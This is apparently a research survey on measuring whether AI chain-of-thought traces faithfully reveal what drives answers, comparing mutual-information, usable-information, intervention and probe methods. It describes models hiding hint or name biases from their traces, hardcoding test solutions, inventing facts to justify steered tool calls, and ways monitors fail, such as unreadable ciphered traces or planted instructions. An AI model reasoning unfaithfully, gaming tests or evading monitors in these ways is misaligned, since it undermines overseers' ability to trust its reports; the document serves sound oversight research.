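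This makes completeness a weak test of disclosure. In the trigonometry problem described earlier, a model invented a derivation that ended in the hinted answer, 4. If the derivation's last line always predicts the answer, I(X;O|Z) is zero even though the hint never appears in the trace. A test of necessity could still detect this case, because the derivation had little effect on the answer.

A model's answer can depend on its trace even when the trace omits a hint that influenced it. Macar and colleagues studied such cases in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint raised the rate of a particular wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted in the beginning of the trace, and let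 the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the trace, usually with a gradual increase. The hint seems to have biased many small steps rather than replaced the reasoning. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint.

They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B screened resumes that were identical except for the candidate's name. Changing a stereotypically white male name to a Black female one affected the decision, and they estimated that the sentences in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the effect on average. Traces almost never mention such biases. Such a trace could be sufficient, complete and necessary without revealing the bias. Finding the bias requires changing the prompt, for example by swapping the name.

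### What conditioning on the prompt can hide

The open follower's score of zero on I(O;Z|X) is a problem for another reason, which is that its answer may depend entirely on its trace. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, analyzed the general problem long before anyone applied it to chains of thought. They define the strength of a causal link as the effect of cutting it. For the link from trace to answer, this means keeping the prompt but replacing its trace with one drawn at random from the traces for all prompts. The answers then follow the distribution

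p_cut(o|x) = Σ_z p(z) · p(o|x,z)

The causal strength is the average KL divergence from p_cut(O|x) to p(O|x,z). Janzing and colleagues show that it has two parts:

causal strength = I(O;Z|X) + average over x of D( p(O|x) ‖ p_cut(O|x) )

The added term can't be negative, so I(O;Z|X) never overstates causal strength by this definition but can understate it. The term is zero if the traces don't depend on the prompt. It matters most when the prompt nearly determines the trace, because the trace then adds little information beyond the prompt.

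Suppose the open follower always gives the answer that its trace names. With traces drawn at random from both versions of the prompt, it would answer A half the time and B half the time, instead of always following the professor. The added term is one bit, so the causal strength is one bit although I(O;Z|X) is zero. Now suppose the follower takes its answer straight from the hint and ignores the trace. Swapping traces would not change its answers, so the causal strength would be zero. The two followers produce identical transcripts, so we can tell them apart only by intervening.

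*Quantifying causal influences* describes a device that compares two inputs. Similarly, suppose a language model copies a number from the prompt into its trace, then reports whether the copy matches the original. If it always copies correctly, it always reports a match, and I(O;Z|X) is zero. If two numbers are equally common and someone instead draws the trace at random, the model will report a mismatch half the time, and the causal strength is again one bit.

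A language model assigns a probability to any text, so one can calculate p_cut even for prompt-trace pairs that never occur naturally. The difficulty is choosing which prompts to draw traces from. Pasting a chemistry trace after a history question mostly tests how the model handles nonsense. Swapping traces makes more sense between close variants of a prompt, such as the same question with different hints.

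*Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) departs further from normal behavior by defining causal strength as the most information that any distribution of inputs could send through the link. For a model, those inputs would include traces it never writes. Janzing and colleagues had considered this option but preferred to measure the influence of inputs as they actually occur, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data.

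### Masks and gradients

Jia and colleagues use measures that take less work and don't require anyone to write or choose a replacement trace. To measure sufficiency, they give the trace to a separate reference model and compute the entropy of its predicted answers. For the other requirements, they change which text the answer can draw on, or calculate how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text.

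The first approach uses attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens as it processes a new one. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt gives a distribution that they write as p(O|Z), and blocking attention from the answer to the trace gives p(O|X). They compare each with the ordinary output:

KL-DE = D( p(O|X,Z) ‖ p(O|Z) )

KL-Nec = D( p(O|X,Z) ‖ p(O|X) )

DE stands for direct effect. A low KL-DE is meant to indicate completeness, and a high KL-Nec to indicate necessity.

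Despite the notation, these distributions differ from the ones in the definitions of mutual information. In I(O;Z|X), p(O|X) is an average over the traces the model would write, but here it is the output of a network that cannot attend to the trace. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt also leaves some of the prompt's influence in place, because the trace tokens can still attend to the prompt and their internal activations may carry information about it that the words do not express. The gains from filler tokens suggest this is a practical concern.

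The gradient measures estimate how much the answer would respond to a slight change in each token. Let g_t be the size of the gradient of −log p(answer) with respect to the embedding of token t, which is the vector that represents that token in the network. Then

Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the trace) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

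Jia and colleagues want Grad-DE to be low and Grad-Nec to be high. Both are sums, so a long trace can get a large share by having more tokens. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a reasoning step is a larger change. Jia and colleagues call all of these measures diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests. They favor the gradient measures partly because KL-Nec ranked two models in the wrong order in their validation.

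They also ran a more direct test on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess. They altered the guess in either the prompt or the trace and compared how much each change shifted the answer's probabilities. The guess was right in 75% of the training problems. Over ordinary training on these problems, a one-billion-parameter model's answers became more sensitive to the guess in the prompt relative to the one in the trace.

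### Editing an intermediate structure

After someone edits free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what the answer should become. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from an intermediate structure. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, a model fills in a checklist of true or false items, and the weights of the true items add up to the grade. If someone flips an item, the rule determines what the new grade should be.

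They tested 12 models on four benchmarks. First they checked whether each model's decision followed from its own structure. Then they edited the structure, either correcting an error or introducing one, and asked for a new decision. The averages across the models were as follows:

| Task | Decision follows the original structure | Decision follows both the original and the edited structure |
|---|---|---|
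| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 46% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting what code outputs | 46% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues turned off random sampling, so each model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. I(O;Z|X) would therefore be zero throughout this experiment, whether or not the decisions depended on the structures.

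The largest drop for any single model was on the coding task, where Qwen3-235B's output matched its own record of the program's steps 74% of the time but matched both the original and the edited record only 16% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong coding models work out the result directly from the program, which is still in the prompt. The drop shows that the record doesn't control the answer, but ignoring a record that contradicts the program is also sensible. Telling models to trust the edited structure had mixed results. With the strongest wording, the share of Qwen3-8B's decisions that followed both structures rose from 52% to 63% in grading and fell from 31% to 21% in checking claims.

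Some failures may also have come from difficulty in applying the rule. In a further test, eight models only had to pass the structure to an external tool, which computed the decision. The gap between the two kinds of consistency fell below three percentage points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of the calculation. That is plausible for grading, where the model has to add up weights. But the tool also prevents the model from reaching a decision by another route, so the test mainly shows that models can copy an edited structure, and is weaker evidence that they would rely on it when deciding for themselves.

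### Whether an edited trace is a fair test

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues object that editing a trace leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model may still recall a deleted fact and give the same answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), they instead train the model to forget what a reasoning step says, then have it answer without a trace. If the answer changes and the model's other abilities remain intact, they count the step as faithful. They treat the result as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may know several routes to the same answer. This tests whether a trace reflects knowledge that the model uses anyway, not whether writing the trace affects the answer, though a monitor may care about either.

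Interventions are still needed even when researchers can look inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a trace. The two sets generally overlapped a good deal. The researchers then removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. When one measure of overlap was above its median, the drop was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. This shows that a plausible sign of faithfulness can be a poor guide to what drives an answer, though it isn't direct evidence against I(O;Z|X), which doesn't measure feature overlap.

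A more serious objection to editing is that the model may be reacting to text it would never have written, as the weak effects of handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario suggest. Macar and colleagues also examined the text just after each insertion and found that handwritten sentences had no visible effect on it in 24.5% of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model produced at that point. A model that carries on as before may be ignoring an odd insertion rather than its reasoning in general.

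To fix this, they have the model write many continuations from the same point, select those that express the desired meaning, and see where they lead. This is still an intervention, but it uses text that the model could plausibly have produced. It also brings the method closer to I(O;Z|X). Resampling the whole trace and comparing the answers after one trace with those after all the others is essentially the comparison that I(O;Z|X) averages.

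Like I(O;Z|X), resampling can therefore only test alternatives that the model sometimes writes. If a model always multiplies two numbers correctly in its trace, resampling will not show what it would do after a wrong product. Testing that requires inserting the error, which leaves some uncertainty about whether the model is responding to the arithmetic or to the strangeness of the text.

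## The case for counting only what a limited reader can use

Suppose a model always multiplies 47 by 86 correctly after writing out the working. Its answer never varies, so I(O;Z|X) is zero. But a person who can't multiply the numbers in their head would learn the product from the working, and it seems wrong to count that as nothing. Usable information is meant to count it, by measuring how much a text improves the predictions of a reader with limited abilities. I(O;Z|X) is calculated as if the reader could already work out everything that follows from the prompt.

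### Why Shannon information ignores difficulty

I(O;Z|X) comes from the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, which puts no limit on how much computing the reader can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. With RSA encryption and a public encryption key, such a reader could convert between the original and encrypted text, so both contain the same Shannon information about any topic, even though real readers can use only the original.

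Computation can't create Shannon information either. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, if t is any procedure that transforms a text W, then

I(t(W);O) ≤ I(W;O)

Decrypting a message or multiplying two numbers from a prompt can lose information about O but can't add any.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this is a poor description of how learning systems behave. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned only from the rules and its own practice games. The rules and the learning procedure are both short, so by the usual accounting AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it became a large network that plays better than any human.

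Because I(O;Z|X) assumes an unlimited reader, it overstates what a monitor can learn about the answer from some chains of thought and understates it for others. It gives full credit to a trace written in a cipher that no monitor can break, and no credit to working that a monitor needs but an unlimited reader doesn't.

### Measuring information for a particular reader

Xu and colleagues describe a reader by a predictive family, V, which is the set of prediction rules that the reader can use. Each rule f takes a text and returns a probability for every possible answer. V might be all the rules that a neural network of a certain size can learn, for example. The V-entropy is the average surprise under the best rule in the family:

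H_V(O|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](o)

Here f[x](o) is the probability that rule f gives to answer o after reading x. The minimum is strictly an infimum, since there may be no single best rule. V-entropy is never lower than ordinary entropy, because no rule can beat the true probabilities on average. The family must also let the reader ignore a text and make the same prediction regardless of its content. This guarantees that more text never hurts the best rule.

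Xu and colleagues define the information that one text gives about an outcome. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to what a text adds when the reader already has another one. For a prompt and a trace, this is

I_V(Z→O|X) = H_V(O|X) − H_V(O|X,Z)

This conditional V-information has the same form as I(O;Z|X) and equals it if V contains every possible prediction rule. Researchers can estimate it by training one predictor on prompts alone and another on prompts with their traces, then comparing the two predictors' average log loss on new examples.

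Hewitt and colleagues studied how much the layers of a language model reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. Comparing a predictor that sees only the layer with one that sees only the word would penalize the layer for lacking information the reader already has. When they gave the word to both predictors, the apparent loss of information between two layers of a model called ELMo shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Likewise, if both predictors see the question, a trace doesn't have to repeat it to get credit for what the trace adds.

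In the 47 × 86 example, a limited reader might be able to add but not multiply two-digit numbers. If the best it can do from the prompt on questions like this is to spread its probability evenly over 64 plausible products, its V-entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The trace then gives the partial products, 47 × 80 = 3760 and 47 × 6 = 282. The reader adds them and assigns 95% probability to the correct total, 4042, which leaves log₂(1/0.95) = 0.07 bits. The trace is therefore worth 5.93 bits to this reader, although I(O;Z|X) is zero.

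The value is different for other readers, and for a trace that gives the product with no working:

| Reader | Uncertainty from the prompt (bits) | Gain from the partial products | Gain from a trace that only states "4042" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can multiply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can add but not multiply | 6 | 5.93 | 6 |
| Can only copy | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The trace helps only the reader in the middle row. Xu and colleagues prove that adding rules to a family can never raise its V-entropy. But the gain is a difference between two entropies, so it can rise or fall as rules are added, because a better reader may get more out of the trace or may need it less.

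As with I(O;Z|X), one can also score a single sample by subtracting the reader's surprise at the answer with the trace from its surprise without the trace. This score can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes for the unconditional version. A negative score means that the reader predicted the answer worse with the trace than without it.

Usable information doesn't fix every case in which I(O;Z|X) is zero. The open follower in the previous section always announced the professor's answer and then gave it. A reader that can find the professor's answer in the prompt, and has learned that the model always follows it, gains nothing from the trace. V-information can exceed I(O;Z|X) only when the trace saves the reader some work.

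### Why a trace can help more than the answer

Anwar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which monitors that read traces did better than monitors that read outputs. They use V-information to explain how this can happen even though an ideal monitor does at least as well with the answer as with the trace.

A program may cheat in a way that is hard to spot in the code, while the trace makes it obvious. One model in their experiments wrote "let's just hardcode the solutions for these specific cases" before doing so. The program contains at least as much Shannon information about the cheating, but a monitor may be able to use more of what is in the trace:

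I_V(Z→Y|X) > I_V(O→Y|X)

A real monitor may also fall short of the best rule in its family. Let e_Z be the extra surprise this costs the trace monitor on average, and e_O the extra surprise for the monitor that reads the answer. Their proof implies that the trace monitor's advantage in log loss is exactly

[ I_V(Z→Y|X) − I_V(O→Y|X) ] − [ e_Z − e_O ]

So the trace monitor wins if the trace's advantage in usable information is larger than any disadvantage in the monitor's skill at reading it.

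### REV: what an explanation adds to a restatement

Researchers first applied conditional V-information to written reasoning as a way to grade explanations, which they call rationales. Earlier metrics checked whether an explanation helped a second model predict the answer, so they could give a high score to one that only restated the question and answer. For example, a model asked where to keep mushrooms fresh might answer "refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.

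Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to measure only what an explanation adds to such a restatement. Let B be a sentence that combines the question and the answer, and let Z be the explanation, whether the model wrote it before or after answering. Then

REV = I_V(Z→O|B) = H_V(O|B) − H_V(O|Z,B)

They used a language model to write the restatements for commonsense questions. They then fine-tuned two copies of another model, T5 Large, on correct answers with human-written explanations. One copy, g′, learned to predict the answer from the restatement. The other, g, learned to predict it from the restatement and the explanation. The score for a single explanation is

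log g[z,b](o) − log g′[b](o)

A positive score is meant to show that the explanation adds support for the answer, and a score near zero is meant to show that it only restates the answer. A negative score suggests that the explanation supports something else.

Their main test used ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five choices each. Human-written explanations averaged 0.79. Explanations by a T5 model scored 0.78 when the researchers gave it the correct answer to explain, 0.58 when it chose an answer and then explained it, and 0.56 when it wrote the explanation before choosing. People who rated explanations for 230 of the questions ranked the four groups in the same order. Two older metrics reversed the order of the last two groups and gave high scores to bare restatements.

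The same ranking shows that REV isn't a test of faithfulness. Explanations written after the answer can't have helped produce it, yet they scored slightly higher than those the model wrote first. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to their method of choosing the answer, which weakened the answer's connection to the explanation.

They also scored chains of thought from two large models of the time. GPT-3 answered 77% of the commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their chains of thought had similar average scores, 0.92 and 0.99 respectively. Chains of thought that led to wrong answers scored about as well as those that led to right ones. This is a weakness for grading the quality of reasoning, but it matters less for monitoring, where the goal is to predict what the model will do, whether or not it is right.

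### RORA and label leakage

In REV, the restatement already contains the answer. If a reader can always pick the answer out of it, the reader has no uncertainty left and no explanation can score above zero. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem and also shows that an explanation that merely repeated the question scored 0.436 on REV, more than human-written explanations scored on any of the paper's datasets, presumably because a reader with both the question and the restatement can find the answer by comparing them.

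Conditioning on the prompt instead, as in I_V(Z→O|X), avoids these problems but rewards label leakage. An explanation that says "the answer is True" predicts the answer very well without giving any reason for it. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide an explanation into the part that leaks the answer and the rest, Z_R, and aim to score only the rest:

RORA = I_V(Z_R→O|X) = H_V(O|X) − H_V(O|X,Z_R)

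Real sentences don't divide so neatly, so they approximate this by training a reader to disregard leaks. First, they have a small, simple classifier predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find which words it relies on. Such a classifier is unlikely to follow an argument, so these words are probably giveaways. Another model then rewrites the giveaways to suit each possible answer, while the correct answer stays the same. For a question whose correct answer is True, the training data contains one explanation that ends "the answer is True" and another that ends "the answer is False".

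The evaluator trains on all of these versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards a single rule that works equally well on each. A rule that relied on the giveaways would fail this requirement. Blanking out the giveaways doesn't work as well, because a blank can be a clue too. In English, a blank just before the main verb often replaces a "not". The final score is the log probability that the evaluator assigns to the answer, minus the log probability from a model given only the question.

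They tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts:

| Explanation | I_V(Z→O\|X), no correction | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus a statement of the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restatement of the question and answer | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Statement of the answer only | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

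Without a correction, a statement of the answer scores close to 0.693 nats, the maximum for a balanced true-or-false question. With RORA, adding that statement to the human-written facts barely changes their score, and the statement alone scores much lower than the facts.

RORA's scores for individual explanations also correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. RORA and the human raters both ranked GPT-4 first on average explanation quality, followed by GPT-3.5, Llama2-7B and Flan-T5 Large, but this is weaker evidence because the uncorrected measure gave the same ranking. REV also did better on ECQA than on StrategyQA, scoring human-written explanations well above bare statements of the answer.

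Leakage is a flaw in an explanation, which fails if it only states the answer. But a chain of thought that works through an equation will normally end by stating the result, which helps a monitor. Leakage becomes more worrying if developers train a model to raise its score, since the model could easily do so by copying the answer into the trace. RORA's correction targets simple giveaways. In the trigonometry problem described earlier, where a model invented steps to reach a hinted answer, removing the final "4" would leave those steps in place, and they might still score well.

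### What a practical monitor loses

V-information describes the best rule in a family, and a developer's actual monitor may be worse. Anwar and colleagues divide its shortfall into two parts. They treat the monitor as if it used the prompt and trace to form an expectation about the answer, q(o|x,z), and then judged whether such an answer would have the attribute, v(y|x,o). The ideal monitor does the same with the model's true probabilities, p(o|x,z), and a perfect judgment, g(y|x,o). The two kinds of error are

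information gap = average D( p(O|x,z) ‖ q(O|x,z) )

elicitation error = average D( g(Y|x,o) ‖ v(Y|x,o) )

The information gap is large if the monitor misreads what the trace implies about the answer. The elicitation error is large if the monitor would misjudge the answer even after predicting it correctly. The average KL divergence from the practical monitor's prediction to the ideal one is at most the sum of these errors, and the loss in accuracy is at most

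√( 2 × (information gap + elicitation error) )

with the errors in nats.

Suppose a trace shows that the model will certainly hardcode its outputs, but the monitor assigns this a probability of only 90%. The information gap is log(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats. The monitor also assigns a 95% probability that hardcoding counts as cheating, when it certainly does, so the elicitation error is 0.051 nats. If the monitor assigns no probability to cheating without hardcoding, its overall probability of cheating is 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. The formula allows for a loss of up to 56 percentage points in accuracy, but the actual loss is zero because the monitor reaches the right verdict. The decomposition is therefore more useful for finding the source of an error than for predicting how much the error will reduce accuracy.

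The two errors have different remedies. A monitor that has never seen a model write "heron" before every answer A would have a large information gap, and training it on examples from that model would reduce the gap. Reducing elicitation error takes a more capable monitor, more computation for each judgment, or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which are not very good at hiding their reasoning in code. Their examples are monitors that accept a misleading rationalization or follow instructions planted in the text.

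Using the model's own probabilities to predict its answers makes q equal to p, so the information gap is zero by definition and only the elicitation error remains. The usual estimate of I(O;Z|X) uses these probabilities, so it leaves out any difficulty an outside reader would have in interpreting the trace. A trace may be more informative to the model that wrote it than to that reader.

Anwar and colleagues also show that the information a practical monitor gets from a trace is never more than I(Y;Z|X). In the multiplication example, the reader who could only add gained 5.93 bits even though the Shannon information was zero. The two results are consistent because they measure the gain from different baselines. V-information uses the reader's unaided prediction from the prompt, while Anwar and colleagues average the monitor's predictions over all the traces the model would write. If the model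 always writes the same working, that average already includes the benefit of reading it, so the gain is zero.

### The choice of reader

A score based on usable information depends on the reader. When Chen and colleagues replaced T5 Large with three other models, the scores of the same explanations changed, although the order of the four groups didn't. In the multiplication example, the same trace gives a reader 5.93 bits before it learns to multiply and none afterward. A developer who upgraded a monitor could see the score fall and wrongly conclude that the traces had become less informative. A developer could also choose the reader that gave the most favorable score. The theory doesn't prevent this because, according to Hewitt and colleagues, the choice of family has to come from outside it.

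The reply is that oversight always has a particular reader. A company checks traces with a particular model and budget, and needs to know what that model can detect. I(O;Z|X) also assumes a reader, one that has unlimited computing power and knows the model's exact probabilities, and nobody can deploy such a monitor. The reply is convincing for monitoring if developers name the reader and report its uncertainty about the answer both before and after it reads the trace. A fall in the uncertainty before reading would show that the reader had become better at predicting the answer from the prompt.

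The reply is weaker if the goal is to measure faithfulness. Positive V-information doesn't show that a trace affected the answer, whereas a positive I(O;Z|X) does for whole traces that the model wrote itself. A model could have memorized that 47 × 86 is 4042 and written out correct working that it never used, and the reader who can only add would still gain 5.93 bits from that working.

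## Whether it separates reasoning from explanation after the fact

In the multiplication example, I(O;Z|X) is zero for any model that always answers correctly, whether it memorized the product and its trace is a post-hoc explanation, or it needed the trace to produce the answer.

### Six toy models

Some hypothetical models show when this kind of confusion arises. Each answers one prompt many times, and the possible answers are A and B.

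- The decorator always answers A because of something in the prompt. Its traces vary, but they have no effect on the answer.
- The coin-flipper opens its trace by naming A or B at random. The rest of the trace justifies that choice, and the answer follows it.
- The calculator can't answer without written working. The working always leads to A.
- The explorer starts without a favorite and tries different lines of reasoning. Half of its traces arrive at A and half at B, and it gives the answer it arrives at.
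- The bypasser has a hint in its prompt that favors A. It answers A 80% of the time, whatever its trace says.
- The slanted reasoner has the same hint. In 80% of runs its trace argues for A without mentioning the hint, and in the rest it argues for B. The answer always follows the argument.

For the last two, the uncertainty before reading the trace is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.72 bits

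The bypasser's trace removes none of this and the slanted reasoner's removes all of it.

| Model | H(O\|X), bits | H(O\|X,Z), bits | I(O;Z\|X), bits | Did the reasoning produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorator | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Coin-flipper | 1 | 0 | 1 | No, the opening sentence did |
| Calculator | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Explorer | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Bypasser | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | No |
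| Slanted reasoner | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | Yes, under the influence of a hint it omits |

The calculator's score is too low, and it would be higher if the calculator were worse at arithmetic. If it made an error in 10% of runs and answered B in those runs, I(O;Z|X) would be 0.47 bits. If it did so in only 1% of runs, I(O;Z|X) would be 0.08 bits, although the model depends on its working just as much in both cases.

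The coin-flipper's score correctly measures influence, since changing the opening sentence would change the answer. But it is too high as a measure of reasoning, because that sentence supplies the whole bit and the arguments after it add nothing. The explorer gets the same total from arguments that did decide the answer.

Whether the slanted reasoner's score is an error depends on which property one wants to measure. Its argument led to the answer, so the trace isn't a post-hoc explanation, but it isn't fully faithful either because it omits why the argument went the way it did. The slanted reasoner is also the most realistic of the six models. Macar and colleagues studied undisclosed hints and names on resumes, and found that much of their influence passed through the reasoning in this way.

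The slanted reasoner would still score 0.72 bits if every trace explicitly mentioned the hint. A stronger hidden influence would lower the score. The model would score 1 bit without the hint if its traces were split evenly between two answers, but 0.29 bits if the hint led 95% of traces to A, and zero if it led all of them there. The score falls only because the answers become less varied, which would also happen if the prompt contained a good reason to answer A.

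Averaging over many prompts can hide these errors. If a model behaves like the calculator on half the prompts in a test set and like the coin-flipper on the other half, the average is 0.5 bits, and the reasoning matters only on the prompts that score zero. A test set split evenly between the decorator and the explorer has the same average, but the reasoning matters only on the prompts that score 1 bit.

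### Answers settled before the trace begins

None of the six models picks an answer at random before writing, leaves the choice unstated and then writes a justification. An ordinary language model can't do this, because its activations before the trace are the same in every run of a prompt. So if a model has fully settled on a one-letter answer before writing, it gives that letter in every run, and I(O;Z|X) is zero.

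The measure separates reasoning from explanation after the fact better than its advocates suggest. Anwar and colleagues concede that I(O;Z|X) can be positive when the trace is a post-hoc explanation. For a one-letter answer, this requires a choice made inside the trace, as with the coin-flipper, or a cause that the recorded prompt leaves out. It happens more easily with long answers. Suppose a prompt always leads a model to write a program that cheats, and the trace mentions variable names that the program then uses. The trace helps predict the names, so I(O;Z|X) is positive even though the prompt already determined that the program would cheat. The trace's information about whether the program cheats, I(Y;Z|X), would be zero.

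Esakkiraja and colleagues tested how often real models settle an answer this early, using requests where a model had to decide whether to call a tool. They trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B from just before the trace began, using two benchmarks. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen case with a tool call higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing would get 0.5. The probes exceeded 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and 0.95 in three.

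The early prediction also agreed more than 80% of the time with a probe at the end of the trace, which almost perfectly matched the model's decision. For a yes/no decision, a predictor that is right 80% of the time leaves at most 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average, by Fano's inequality. The early activations depend only on the prompt, so H(O|X), the upper limit on I(O;Z|X), is also at most 0.72 bits. A more accurate probe would lower this limit. Early commitment therefore rules out the highest values of I(O;Z|X), but 0.72 bits leaves plenty of room for traces that change the decision.

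A probe only predicts. To test whether the signal it reads affects the decision, the researchers steered the models. They averaged the early activations in cases that ended with a tool call, subtracted the average for the other cases, and added or subtracted multiples of the difference while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. They tried this on 100 new examples in each direction. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting:

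| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect wasn't just general disruption.

The traces changed to suit the new decisions. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it acknowledged that the tool only adjusted the volume, then reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models acted as judges and sorted the changed traces into categories. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B towards tool calls on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category for 58 flipped decisions,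 and in 53 of these the trace invented a fact, a default value or a user's wish to support the call. When steering pushed the other way, the most common change was more hesitation, and there was no flip that both judges classed as invention. Models may invent support mainly when they lack a good reason to act.

Another result from the same experiments suggests that these traces do affect the model's decisions. Qwen3-4B can also answer without a trace. At the strongest setting, steering flipped 18% to 29% of its decisions without a trace and 26% to 62% with one, and the rate was higher with a trace in all four comparisons. If the trace had no effect, writing one should not have changed the rate. Steering may have worked partly by slanting the reasoning, as the hint does in the slanted reasoner. But the researchers steered at every token, so longer responses received more steering, including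 at the moment of decision, which could also explain the higher rates. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that steers only part of the response.

Boppana and colleagues found traces that look more like explanation after the fact. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to MMLU questions, their probe had at least 90% confidence in the model's eventual answer throughout. On one question about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. In the high-confidence responses, the model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realization about half as often per step as in the others.

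Other responses to the same questions looked more like real reasoning. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option had reached 90% when the trace turned to a difference between two versions of the language. Both the trace and the probe then switched to another option. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance. If DeepSeek-R1 reliably reached the same answer to such a question, it would be behaving like the calculator. I(O;Z|X) would then be near zero for both that question and the "New World Order" question, but a probe would distinguish them. A probe can miss an answer that the model has encoded in some other form, though, so failing to find an answer early is weaker evidence than finding one.

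### Traces written to fit a known answer

Researchers can use a probe to infer that a model's answer came before its reasoning. They can also create this order by giving a model both a question and an answer and asking for reasoning that connects them. Developers do this to produce training data when they have good answers but no record of how anyone reached them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the known answer affects such reasoning in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*.

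The researchers used open-ended questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and answers from a pipeline built on Qwen3-Max. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote the traces. The researchers scored each trace in three ways, which they call forms of anchoring.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that turn up in the trace, leaving out words already in the question and giving rarer words more weight. Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the trace is to predict for a model that can see the answer. At five points in the trace, they computed the entropy of the next token with and without the answer in view, and averaged the differences. Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the answer's surprise that the trace removes:

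[ log p(o|x,z) − log p₀(o|x) ] / [ −log p₀(o|x) ]

Here p₀ is the no-trace baseline, the probability of the answer given only the question, and negative values are set to zero. The numerator is close to the single-sample score whose average is I(O;Z|X), but that score uses the marginal answer distribution instead of p₀.

The scores below are multiplied by 100. The last column gives the median of four average scores, one for each method of writing a trace with the answer in view.

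| Form of anchoring | Model saw only the question | Model also saw the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 5.75 | 12.77 |
| Trajectory | 2.30 | 33.09 |
| Probabilistic | 0.26 | 5.58 |

Traces written to justify a known answer therefore scored about twenty times as high on the measure most like I(O;Z|X), so using high scores to find genuine reasoning would have picked the justifications instead.

But the comparison exaggerates the problem. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the traces that were based on the question alone, while the answers came from the Qwen3-Max pipeline. Those traces may have been leading to different answers, and long open-ended answers can differ in many ways. A fairer test would score each trace on the answer it led to. The experiment shows that a post-hoc trace can be informative about its answer, but not that it is more informative than real reasoning is about the answer it produces.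 Peng and colleagues also describe probabilistic anchoring as a proxy that depends on the scoring model, not an estimate of mutual information.

Trajectory anchoring may seem better suited to finding post-hoc traces, since it measures the influence of the answer on the trace instead of the reverse. But mutual information is symmetric. One can compute it from the uncertainty about the trace as well as from the uncertainty about the answer:

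I(O;Z|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,O)

Splitting the trace into tokens z₁, z₂ and so on turns the right-hand side into a sum:

I(O;Z|X) = Σ_t [ H(z_t|X,z_<t) − H(z_t|X,O,z_<t) ]

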